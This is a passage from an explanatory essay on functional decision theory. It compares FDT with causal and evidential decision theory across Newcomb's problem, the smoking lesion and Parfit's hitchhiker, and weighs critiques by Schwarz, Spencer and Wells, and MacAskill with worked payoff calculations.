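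The argument is also more than a restatement of CDT. The causal dominance principle follows from CDT, as Spencer and Wells show, but it applies to far fewer cases. For example, it doesn't settle whether to enter the raffle, because buying a ticket is better if the ticket wins and worse if it loses. A two-boxer may find the principle obvious and accept CDT partly because CDT implies it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's reply therefore defends FDT against the argument without refuting it. Someone who already builds hypotheticals in FDT's way has no reason to accept the causal dominance principle, so two-boxers can't use it to show that she is wrong by her own standards. But the reply gives two-boxers no reason to abandon the principle, and an FDT agent can't use her own notion of dominance against CDT either.

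A refutation would need a case in which even two-boxers ought to choose a causally dominated act. Spencer and Wells think they have found one. An agent presses a white or a black button and receives the contents of the box of the same colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected her not to choose and nothing in the other. She may press with either hand and gets an extra $5 for using her right. The predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

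Wherever the money is, pressing white with her right hand pays $5 more than with her left, and the same goes for black. But a right-handed press wins the $100 only a tenth of the time, so it pays $15 on average, while a left-handed press pays $50. Spencer and Wells say she should use her left hand. If they are right, the causal dominance principle is false, and the standard argument for two-boxing fails.

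Spencer and Wells still defend taking both boxes, but with a different argument. The actual value of an act is the value of the outcome that would result from it. They hold that a rational agent should maximise actual value when she can know which act does so and would still know it after settling on that act. The agent with the buttons cannot know this, because as soon as she expects to press white, she has reason to think that black would have paid more. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can be confident that she will take both boxes and that doing so pays $1,000 more than taking only B would. This argument avoids the causal dominance principle, but it still depends on what would happen if she took only B. Spencer and Wells hold the earlier prediction fixed when they evaluate that possibility, which an FDT agent would not accept.

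### What would happen if she took one box

Schwarz thinks that ordinary English favours the two-boxer here. Suppose the box that might have held the million is empty. It is a normal box, the agent cannot affect its contents, and the predictor has made mistakes before. It is natural to say that if she took only that box, she would get an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if she would get a million. Schwarz grants that a "backtracking" reading, which revises the past to fit the supposed act, can support their answer if the predictor is highly reliable. But the ordinary reading remains available, and he finds it much more natural than the backtracking one when the predictor is less reliable.

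Arbital's online article *Newcomb's Problem* describes how a CDT agent decides to take both boxes. She imagines the world exactly as it is up to the moment of her act, changes only the act, and then imagines time running forward, so an empty box stays empty whatever she chooses.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what they think is wrong with this by imagining a CDT agent who has just faced a perfect predictor and is walking away with $1,000. If someone asks her what would have happened had she taken only one box, she will say that she would have left with nothing, which would require the perfect predictor to have been wrong.

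Much of this oddness comes from the predictor's perfection. Against a 99% predictor, one one-boxer in a hundred finds an empty box, so the CDT agent is imagining something that sometimes happens. Schwarz also denies that the agent has to imagine her act differing from her decision function's output. In the scenario she considers, her function outputs "one box", she takes one box, and the prediction is wrong. If so, she is not like someone imagining a calculator that displays the wrong answer to a sum. An FDT agent can reply that if the function's output were different, the predictor's model would have produced that different output too, but a two-boxer who holds the prediction fixed will not accept this.

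Schwarz advises Yudkowsky and Soares to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent took one box. Instead, they should say that she ought to evaluate one-boxing by supposing that FDT outputs "one box". Their calculation would stay the same, because the FDT equation already intervenes on the decision node and not on the act. But they would need to explain why she should choose by this supposition when the ordinary one favours taking both boxes. Their main reason is that agents who choose the way FDT does get more of what they want.

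### Whether the problem rewards irrationality

On average, 99 out of 100 one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and one leaves with nothing, while 99 out of 100 two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one leaves with $1,001,000. Defenders of two-boxing accept these figures. Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce have all replied, in one form or another, that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational agent who ends up poor as a result has done nothing wrong.

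Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be set up to reward a bad way of choosing. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers always pick the act that comes first in the alphabet. This is a terrible way to choose, but its followers would do very well if a reliable predictor paid them and punished everyone else. A two-boxer can say that one-boxers likewise do well in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor rewards the way they choose.

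Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what it predicts the agent will do, however she reaches her decision. An EDT agent, an FDT agent and someone who likes the look of box B all get the million if the predictor foresees that they will take B alone. Yudkowsky and Soares think it unfair to penalise an agent for her decision procedure, over which she may have no say, but not to penalise her for a prediction of her act. They also say that it begs the question to explain away FDT's success by calling one-boxing irrational, since that is what is in dispute. Such an explanation may be reasonable for a theory whose faults are already known from other problems, as they think EDT's are from the smoking lesion.

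The alphabetical case differs from Newcomb's problem in this way, but Spencer and Wells make the charge without claiming that the predictor cares about anyone's reasoning. They picture each choice in a room that contains only the agent and the boxes. One-boxers nearly always choose in rooms that hold more than a million dollars, and two-boxers in rooms that hold $1,000. In either kind of room, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, one-boxers are richer because they choose in better rooms, even though their choices cost them money. In the problem with the buttons, every room contains $105, so Spencer and Wells attribute the left-handers' greater wealth to better choices.

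An FDT agent can accept all of this description except the word "fortune", which Spencer and Wells use for the difference between the rooms. She thinks that the kind of room she is in depends on the output of her decision procedure, so she treats it as something her decision settles. A CDT agent treats it as part of the circumstances in which she decides. The earnings figures fit both accounts, so we can't use them to decide which is right.

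Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to what a parent would want. They say a parent would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, answers that the parent's hopes depend on what the parent knows. A parent who didn't know what was in the opaque box would hope that the daughter followed EDT or FDT. A parent who knew when the daughter didn't would hope that she followed CDT, because the contents are settled and she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

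### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no decision theory does best in every problem. A mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, or only to agents who follow EDT, and an FDT agent would then get nothing. They claim only that FDT appears superior in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

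Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they have no formal definition of fairness, and they give an example of the difficulty. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT or EDT agent may win. This seems unfair to her, yet the punishment depends only on what people do and not on how they decide, which is the same feature that was supposed to make Newcomb's problem fair. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of herself, but they know of no general way to pair problems like this.

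Schwarz thinks the first problem is the word "depends". If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, an EDT agent will often do better than an FDT agent. If it means that the outcome would be different if she behaved differently, a CDT agent will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the box, which is outside her control. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

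MacAskill similarly objects to measuring theories by utility achieved. A two-boxer already thinks two-boxing has the higher expected utility, so she will not accept one-boxers' earnings as proof that she has miscalculated. MacAskill also distinguishes judging acts from judging agents. A causal decision theorist can say that it is best to be the sort of person who one-boxes, even though the right act, once the predictor has gone, is to take both boxes.

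Abram Demski, a researcher who works on theories of this family, proposes a more exact measure in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He says anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it. One can then compare policies by their average payoff, using the probabilities that hold before the agent observes anything. If the setup includes the predictor's examination of the agent, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. This measure avoids the vague notion of fairness, and a causal decision theorist can accept the result, since she too would bind herself to one-boxing before the examination. But she would deny that an agent should use a ranking of policies made at that point to decide what to do after the predictor has filled the boxes.

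## The smoking lesion: smoking

In the smoking lesion problem, an FDT agent smokes. The four payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but here she takes the sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. Smokers often die of lung cancer, but only because an arterial lesion causes people both to love smoking and to develop the disease. The cancer is always fatal, and 99% of people with the lesion get it, compared with 1% of everyone else. The agent can't detect the lesion or do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her even if she dies soon, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

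| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refrains | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent smokes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Smoking Lesion* calls the problem "needlessly confusing" because real cigarettes do cause cancer, and recommends an equivalent problem about toxoplasmosis. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which slightly protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%.

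Suppose 95% of gum-chewers have the gene and only 5% of other people do. Then about 85% of gum-chewers and about 15% of other people die of an abscess, even though chewing lowers the risk both for people with the gene and for people without it. The agent therefore has reason to chew gum, although a friend who hears that she has taken it up has reason to worry about her.

### Newcomb's problem with new names

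Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper with the insight that Newcomb's problem turns into this one if we rename its variables.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Predisposition to take one box, or both | Lesion absent, or present |
| Predictor right, or wrong | Usual effect of having or lacking the lesion, or the opposite |
| Prediction of one box, or both | No cancer, or cancer |
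| Box B full, or empty | Agent alive, or dead |
| Agent takes one box, or both | Agent refrains, or smokes |

An EDT agent can therefore reuse her Newcomb calculation. Her chance of avoiding cancer is 99% given that she refrains and 1% given that she smokes. The expected values are again $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains.

The renamed model assumes that all smokers have the lesion and that nobody else does, but she would refrain even if the correlation were much weaker. Let *s* be the probability that she has the lesion if she smokes, and *t* the probability if she refrains. The lesion cuts her chance of avoiding cancer from 99% to 1%, so the good news in refraining is worth $980,000(*s* − *t*). This exceeds the $1,000 value of smoking when *s* is more than about a tenth of a percentage point above *t*.

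A CDT agent can reuse her Newcomb model too. Her choice doesn't affect the lesion, just as it didn't affect the predictor, so she uses the same probability of cancer for both options. Smoking is then worth $1,000 more, so she smokes.

The FDT agent cannot reuse her graph from Newcomb's problem by renaming its nodes. The arrow from her decision node to the prediction would then run to cancer, implying that whether she gets cancer depends on the output of her decision function. Nothing in the problem supports this, because the cancer develops without any model of how she decides. She has to draw a new graph, with an arrow from the decision node to her act but none to the lesion or the cancer.

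### Two decision functions

The lesion makes people love smoking, so an agent who knew how much she would like a cigarette could probably tell whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to specify both her preferences and what she knows about them. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't, and she cannot tell by introspection which of these two utility functions she has.

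An agent's utilities are part of the input to her decision function, so the function she is running might now be either *S*, which uses the smoker's utilities, or *R*, which uses the non-smoker's. Her graph has a decision node for each. Arrows run into her act from both nodes and from the lesion, because she does whatever *S* outputs if she has the lesion and whatever *R* outputs if she doesn't. Another path runs from the lesion to cancer. No arrow runs into *S* or *R*, as FDT requires, because the lesion determines which function controls her body, not what either function outputs.

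Suppose she has the lesion, and so is running *S* without knowing it. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to having the lesion, and *q* the probability she assigns to *R* outputting "smoke". She sets the node for *S* to each option in turn.

If *S* outputs "smoke", she has the lesion with probability *p*, in which case she smokes and has a 1% chance of avoiding cancer. That is worth $10,000 + $1,000. With probability 1 − *p* she has no lesion, and *R* controls what she does. Her 99% chance of avoiding cancer is then worth $990,000, and there is a chance *q* that she smokes, which she counts as worth $1,000 because she is calculating with the smoker's utilities. Setting *S* to "refrain" changes only what happens if she has the lesion. The totals are

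smoke: *p*($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*)($990,000 + $1,000*q*)

refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*)($990,000 + $1,000*q*).

Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, which is the value of smoking multiplied by the probability that *S* is in control. With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0, smoking is worth $794,200 and refraining $794,000, so she smokes.

The correct value of *q* is zero, although the comparison gives the same result whatever she believes about *q*. An agent without the lesion runs *R*, so she sets the node for *R*. In her calculation, smoking costs her $1 if she has no lesion and makes no difference if she has one. With *p* = 0.2, smoking costs her 80 cents on average, so she refrains.

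Intervening on *S* and conditioning on it give the same result in this calculation. No arrow runs into *S*, and the lesion isn't downstream of it, so if the agent learned what *S* outputs, her probability of having the lesion would still be *p*. The output of *S* is the same mathematical fact for people with and without the lesion. Whether someone smokes, however, is evidence about which function that person runs. FDT's answer therefore depends in large part on modelling the choice as a function's output, and not only on its method for imagining a different output.

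### Using the wrong graph

Suppose the FDT agent carelessly reuses her graph from Newcomb's problem, with an arrow from a single decision node to cancer. She then calculates the same expected values as in that problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains.

She has applied the FDT equation correctly and used the right payoffs. Her only mistake is one arrow in her causal graph, and she could not detect it from the arithmetic. FDT recommends smoking only to an agent who already judges that the lesion does not depend on her decision function.

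She also needs to be very sure of that judgement. Suppose she gives probability *r* to the Newcomb graph and 1 − *r* to a graph in which smoking just adds $1,000. Refraining gains her $979,000 if the Newcomb graph is right and costs her $1,000 if it is wrong, so she should refrain once *r* is slightly above 0.1%. Even an agent who is 99.8% sure that the lesion is independent of her decision function should therefore refrain. The same lopsided stakes supported FDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem, where a small chance of dependence was enough to justify taking one box, but here they count against it. She can be confident enough to smoke because the story stipulates how the disease works, but people relying on real medical statistics seldom could be.

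### Smoking as bad news

If everyone in a population follows FDT under the two-function model, those with the lesion smoke and those without it refrain, so smoking is conclusive evidence of the lesion. When an agent finds herself lighting a cigarette, she can infer that she has a 99% chance of dying of cancer.

That is terrible news, but it gives her no reason to have chosen differently. Even if she had known about the lesion all along, so that *p* was 1, smoking would have been worth $11,000 to her and refraining $10,000. In Newcomb's problem she thinks a different output would have come with a different prediction, but here she thinks that if *S* had output "refrain", she would have had the same lesion and gone without the cigarette.

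In this population smokers average $11,000 and refrainers $990,000, which complicates the argument from earnings. One-boxers end up much richer than two-boxers, and advocates of FDT count this in favour of one-boxing, so an EDT agent can ask why refrainers' wealth doesn't count in favour of refraining.

Advocates of FDT can reply by comparing ways of choosing across everyone who faces the problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they measure an agent by her average utility over repeated trials. If 20% of people have the lesion, a population of FDT agents averages $794,200 a head and a population that always refrains averages $794,000, so smoking comes out $200 ahead. In Newcomb's problem both comparisons favour taking one box, so an advocate could use either. In the smoking lesion only the comparison of whole populations favours FDT. That comparison assumes that the same number of people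 would have the lesion whichever way they all chose, so the earnings can't show that the lesion is independent of the choice.

### Binding oneself in advance

Yudkowsky pointed out that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself in advance to take one box, but not to refrain from smoking. Before the predictor examines her, she would pay up to $979,000 for a binding resolution to take one box, because it would raise her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. She would pay nothing for a resolution not to smoke, and if she loves smoking, she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid such a resolution.

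Yudkowsky and Soares have the second resolution take effect before the cancer spreads, but a resolution made earlier, even in infancy, would do no more good, because the lesion does not depend on what the agent will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2004 article by Burgess for the claim that a CDT agent would welcome one commitment and reject the other. They also name Burgess among the causal decision theorists who accept that a rational agent's advice to herself can change over time. Such a theorist would make the resolution beforehand if it were available, and would otherwise take both boxes. An FDT agent needs no resolutions, because in both problems she already acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act.

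### The tickle defence

EDT can also conclude that she should smoke, but by a different argument. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that an agent can feel her own desires before she acts, a feeling known as the "tickle". If the lesion affects her choice only by making her want to smoke, then once she notices the desire, she can learn nothing more about the lesion from her act.

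Suppose she notices a craving, and 60% of people with that craving have the lesion. Her chance of avoiding cancer is then 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 40.2%, whether or not she smokes, because once she has noticed the craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. An EDT agent who conditions on both the craving and the act finds that smoking is worth $403,000 and refraining $402,000, so she smokes.

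The defence works only if the lesion affects smoking entirely through desires that the agent can detect. If it also gave her an unconscious habit of reaching for cigarettes, her smoking would be evidence of the lesion beyond what her craving had already provided. At these stakes, a tenth of a percentage point of extra evidence would be enough to make her refrain again. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out the defence completely by modelling an agent who cannot observe her own utilities.

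Yudkowsky points out, both alone and with Soares, that an EDT agent who relies on the defence also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor based the prediction on her beliefs and desires, and she knows what those are, her act gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. She would then agree with the CDT agent in both problems, and FDT would still be the only one of the three theories that recommends both smoking and taking one box.

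But the defence may not carry over to Newcomb's problem. Critics have used models of deliberation, in which an agent keeps revising her beliefs as she thinks, to argue that introspection does not break the correlation between her act and the prediction. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that when rational deliberation is adequately understood, introspection does break the correlation in some deliberative processes, though he calls his proposal modest. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think it is unclear whether the defence works in Newcomb's problem.

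Suppose the defence works for the lesion but fails for the predictor, because the predictor foresees how the agent will reason after she has noticed her desires. Her act is then evidence about the box but not about the lesion, so an EDT agent who knows her own desires would smoke and take one box, as an FDT agent does. This is the case in which the defence most seriously threatens FDT's claim to be distinctive.

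### Why the theory's authors disown the problem

Eells also objected that the smoking lesion problem, when fully spelled out, requires agents to choose without knowing what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is contrived. In their model, the agent calculates that smoking is worth $200 more to her than refraining, yet she must somehow fail to notice that only someone with the lesion would get that result.

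They also raise an objection on EDT's behalf. The EDT agent refrains because she believes that smokers tend to have the lesion. But if everyone around her follows EDT and has the same beliefs, nobody smokes, so there is no such correlation and her belief is false. If she had the smoker's utilities and learned that smoking was no evidence of the lesion, she would smoke. So would everyone else with those utilities, which would bring the correlation back.

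An EDT agent's beliefs can be true only if she lives among people who decide differently from her and doesn't realise that she is the exception. This could happen in a population of FDT agents, where those with the lesion smoke and the others refrain. If she learned her statistics there, she would be applying facts about FDT agents' behaviour to herself.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused", say they discuss it only for its historical importance, and advise philosophers to abandon it. Replacing cigarettes with gum would not fix the problem, because the agent would still have to be unaware of her own desires and of how her choices differ from other people's.

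Given this concession, FDT's win over EDT in the smoking lesion doesn't count by their own standard, because they call a problem fair only if the agent's beliefs about it are accurate. Yet their abstract lists that win among FDT's benefits. When they answer the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, they also use EDT's failure in the smoking lesion as independent evidence that EDT is irrational. For that they need a different case, and they prefer XOR blackmail, in which an EDT agent pays for good news even if she knows herself perfectly.

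The two-function model can still support a more modest claim, that a consistent agent can both smoke and take one box, contrary to the old view. This claim requires only a single rule that recommends both acts and a coherent graph for each problem. Yudkowsky and Soares have these whether or not the smoking lesion is fair to EDT. Someone who thinks their graphs are wrong can reject the verdicts, but can't call the combination inconsistent.

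### A better case against EDT

Isaacs and Levinstein constructed a case that serves the same purpose as the smoking lesion without requiring the agent to be ignorant of his desires. Kidnappers secretly toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will free their prisoner, John, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. John then goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes. It is 90% likely to be green if the coin landed heads and 90% likely to be red if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light in any later round is red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

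If John is someone who doesn't pay, the chance that he will be tortured is 90%. If he is someone who pays, the chance is lower, because this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light himself. The exact figure depends on how he should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that it is about 86.7% in a version where the lights also differ in brightness, so that he never has the same experience twice. An EDT agent who cares much more about torture than about a dollar will therefore pay. But paying doesn't affect the coin. It only makes red lights more frequent, so that each one is weaker evidence that he will be tortured.

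The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because John's act is evidence about what he does in the other round even when he knows his desires. EDT can't appeal to earnings either, since payers face torture exactly as often as non-payers and are a dollar or two poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the verdict would plausibly change under a rule that an agent must still favour an act after deciding on it, but they distrust such rules because the rules sometimes forbid every option.

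An FDT agent in John's place takes one of the two correlations into account and ignores the other. His choice in the other round depends on the same decision function, so when he considers the output "pay", he supposes that he pays every time he sees red. The coin does not depend on that function, so paying would not change his chance of torture, and he keeps his money. A CDT agent would also keep his money, just as he would smoke in the smoking lesion, so neither case is a reason to prefer FDT to CDT.

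## Parfit's hitchhiker: paying after the rescue

An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to town if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot make her pay once they arrive, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares take the problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit and ask whether she should pay once she has reached town.

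A CDT agent in town refuses to pay, because nothing she does at the cash machine can undo the rescue and paying would leave her $1,000 poorer. An EDT agent refuses too. In Newcomb's problem, she took only box B because she couldn't see inside it and her choice was evidence that it was full. Here she already knows that the driver rescued her, so paying would give her no further evidence of a rescue and would lose her $1,000.

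Both agents can work this out while they are still in the desert. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so 99 times out of 100 the driver detects the lie and leaves.

The driver detects lies, and this lets him predict what the agent will do only because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she knows how she would act in town. A CDT agent who sincerely but wrongly believed that she would pay could convince the driver, ride to town and keep her money. The calculations below use the same assumption, so the driver is right about the agent's conduct 99% of the time.

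### Why an FDT agent pays

At the cash machine, an FDT agent sets the decision node for the input "I have arrived in town". Arrows run from this node to the driver's judgement and to what the agent does if she arrives. The node is linked to the driver's judgement because what the agent could honestly promise in the desert depended on what her decision function outputs in town.

If she sets the node to "pay", the driver believes her with probability 0.99, and she pays $1,000. With probability 0.01 the driver mistakes her for a liar and leaves her to die. Her expected loss is

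0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

If she sets the node to "refuse", the driver catches the lie with probability 0.99 and leaves her to die. Otherwise she reaches town and keeps her money. Her expected loss is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

The FDT agent therefore pays. CDT and EDT agents refuse and so lose $990,000 on average, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a problem where FDT outperforms both.

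The driver doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If the driver is right with probability *t*, paying and refusing have the same expected loss when $1,000*t* + $1,000,000(1 − *t*) equals $1,000,000*t*. This gives *t* = 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. With a 99% accurate driver, an FDT agent would pay up to about $989,900 after the rescue, based on this calculation alone and not on gratitude or honesty.

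### The same problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the hitchhiker's choice is equivalent to one in a version of Newcomb's problem that they credit to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full. The agent now sees both boxes full and must decide whether to take A as well as B.

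The rescue corresponds to the million, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving box A behind.

| What happens | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued, or B full, and she gives up the $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Rescued, or B full, and she keeps the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Left in the desert, or B empty, and she keeps the $1,000 | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Each figure in the last column is $1,001,000 higher than the one beside it, and adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't affect what an agent should choose. The problems differ only in that someone who finds box B empty still has a choice to make, while someone left in the desert has none.

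To allow for this choice, Yudkowsky and Soares let *q* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes on seeing B empty. The FDT agent sets the node for "both boxes full". If she sets it to "one box", the predictor is right with probability 0.99, B is full, and she gets $1,000,000. If the predictor is wrong, B is empty, and her other decision node, the one for an empty box, controls what she does. She then gets $1,000 with probability *q*. One-boxing is worth

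0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000*q* = $990,000 + $10*q*.

If she sets the node to "both boxes", B is full only if the predictor is wrong, so two-boxing is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000*q* = $10,010 + $990*q*.

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint $10,010 as "$110,00".) One-boxing is better by at least $979,010, whatever *q* is.

The correct value of *q* is 1. The predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so she gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 when the box is empty. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. Each figure is $1,001,000 more than its counterpart in the hitchhiker problem, −$10,990 for paying and −$990,000 for refusing, so the difference between the two options is the same in both problems.

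CDT and EDT agents who see that box B is full take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor can foresee this, so these agents usually find box B empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares report that most people would take both transparent boxes, but many would pay the driver. They suggest that people vividly picture the money in the first case and death in the desert in the second, or that cheating a rescuer feels like a betrayal in a way that outwitting a predictor doesn't. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That is reasonable, but it also means that the popularity of paying the driver gives FDT little support.

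A reader of Schwarz's post proposed a story that removes both the danger and the debt to a rescuer. In Schwarz's restatement, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out what FDT would tell him to do on Friday. It would tell him to return the $9, which amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. Few people would feel that Fred owes her anything. But if Alice is a perfect judge of FDT, an FDT agent returns the money, because returning it leaves him with $11 and keeping it leaves him with $10. He still returns it as long as Alice is right more than about 91% of the time.

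### What the observation rule adds

In the twin prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so FDT's verdicts depend only on which things vary with her decision node. In the hitchhiker problem, she has observed that she is in town before she chooses whether to pay, so the verdict also depends on the fact that an FDT agent doesn't condition on what she observes.

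Suppose she did condition on being in town. Setting the node to "refuse" makes it very likely that the driver left her in the desert, but updating on being in town then leaves only the cases in which the driver made a mistake. In all of those, she is safe and keeps her $1,000. If she sets the node to "pay", the remaining cases are those in which the driver believed her, and in all of them she is safe and $1,000 poorer. The driver's accuracy no longer affects the comparison, so she refuses, even though her graph still has an arrow from the node to the driver's judgement.

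The observation rule isn't sufficient by itself either. Suppose she doesn't condition on being in town, but her graph has no arrow from the node to the driver. Her chance of rescue is then the same whether or not she pays, and paying costs her $1,000 whenever she is rescued.

| Driver's judgement depends on the node | Agent conditions on being in town | Paying compared with refusing |
|---|---|---|
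| Yes | No | $979,010 better |
| Yes | Yes | $1,000 worse |
| No | No | $1,000 × the chance of rescue worse |
| No | Yes | $1,000 worse |

Only an agent who departs from CDT in both ways pays the driver. A reader who was persuaded by the calculator example, and so cooperates with a twin, can therefore refuse to pay without contradiction.

Yudkowsky and Soares's notation is inconsistent here. Their general equation for FDT has no condition on the observation, but their expression for the transparent boxes keeps "OBS = full" beside the intervention. If we read this as a condition, it excludes every case in which box B is empty. One-boxing would then be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so the FDT agent would take both boxes. Their calculation includes the empty-box cases, which is where *q* comes from, so it follows the general equation and contradicts the expression. The expression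 also lacks a closing bracket, so the most likely explanation is a misprint.

The rule has an odd consequence here, which Schwarz notes in the case of blackmail. When the FDT agent evaluates refusing to pay, she mostly considers scenarios in which she is in the desert and never gets the chance to refuse. Normally, supposing that someone does something means imagining a situation in which she does it. Schwarz argues that this undermines the claim that Joyce's theorem covers FDT, because the theorem requires an act to happen on the supposition used to evaluate it. An FDT agent can answer that she is supposing that her decision function outputs refusal, not that she actually refuses. That removes the oddity, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's objection about the theorem.

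### Three arguments for giving up the money

Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box, and each applies at least partly to the hitchhiker.

Yudkowsky and Soares first point out that CDT and EDT agents in the desert would gladly commit to paying, because doing so would cut their expected loss from $990,000 to $10,990. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. This would also save the foresight, and sometimes the money, that real commitments require. But a causal decision theorist can reply, as she did about Newcomb's problem, that a commitment made in the desert would cause her rescue, whereas paying in town causes only the loss of $1,000.

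In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill extends his distinction between judging acts and judging agents into global causal decision theory, which evaluates everything separately by its own expected effects. On this view, it is right to be disposed to pay but still wrong to pay once rescued. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this advice incoherent, because they think using a correct theory should be right by that theory's own standard. MacAskill sees no conflict, because which disposition to have and whether to pay are different questions.

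The next argument relies on a view common among economists, that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. Yet an EDT agent expects $990,000 from opaque boxes and only $11,000 from transparent ones, so she would pay to wear a blindfold. An FDT agent would not. This is a problem for EDT but not for CDT, because a CDT agent takes both boxes either way and expects $11,000 in each version. The economists' principle is also most reliable when nobody responds to what the agent will learn. Here the predictor forecasts what she would do after seeing a full box, so her seeing it changes more than her beliefs.

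Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the argument from utility, which they say gives the other two arguments their force. FDT agents nearly always see a full box, while CDT and EDT agents nearly always see an empty one. The argument's weakness is that its result depends on when we measure utility. FDT agents do better if we count everyone who meets the driver or the predictor, but if we count only those already in town or already looking at a full box, agents who keep the $1,000 do better by exactly that amount.

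### What is no longer at stake

Schwarz argues most forcefully for the second measurement. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. An FDT agent would refuse, since people who refuse rarely get blackmailed, but he finds this irrelevant once the threat has arrived: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He says the same about the million in a transparent box. By this reasoning, a hitchhiker who has reached the cash machine has already been saved and is choosing only whether to keep $1,000.

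Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. He also argues that FDT's success depends on how we measure it. Someone who sees a million in the transparent box does better by following CDT. He says the same of someone who sees an empty box, but this is false in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where an FDT agent who sees an empty box also takes both boxes.

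One reader replied that the situations where CDT agents do better are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and otherwise rarer than those where FDT agents do better. Schwarz accepted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he would rather ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and he thinks selfish CDT agents usually do better by that test. He concedes that he can't show that his test is the right one.

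In another defence, written in answer to Schwarz, the LessWrong user dxu disputes that the victim knows her situation is real. The person facing the threat might exist only in the blackmailer's reasoning about what the victim would do. If she refuses, she is probably hypothetical, because the blackmailer will have foreseen the refusal and left the real person alone. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. This defence is especially hard to apply to the hitchhiker, because the driver only listens for lies and doesn't need a detailed model of the hitchhiker at a cash machine.

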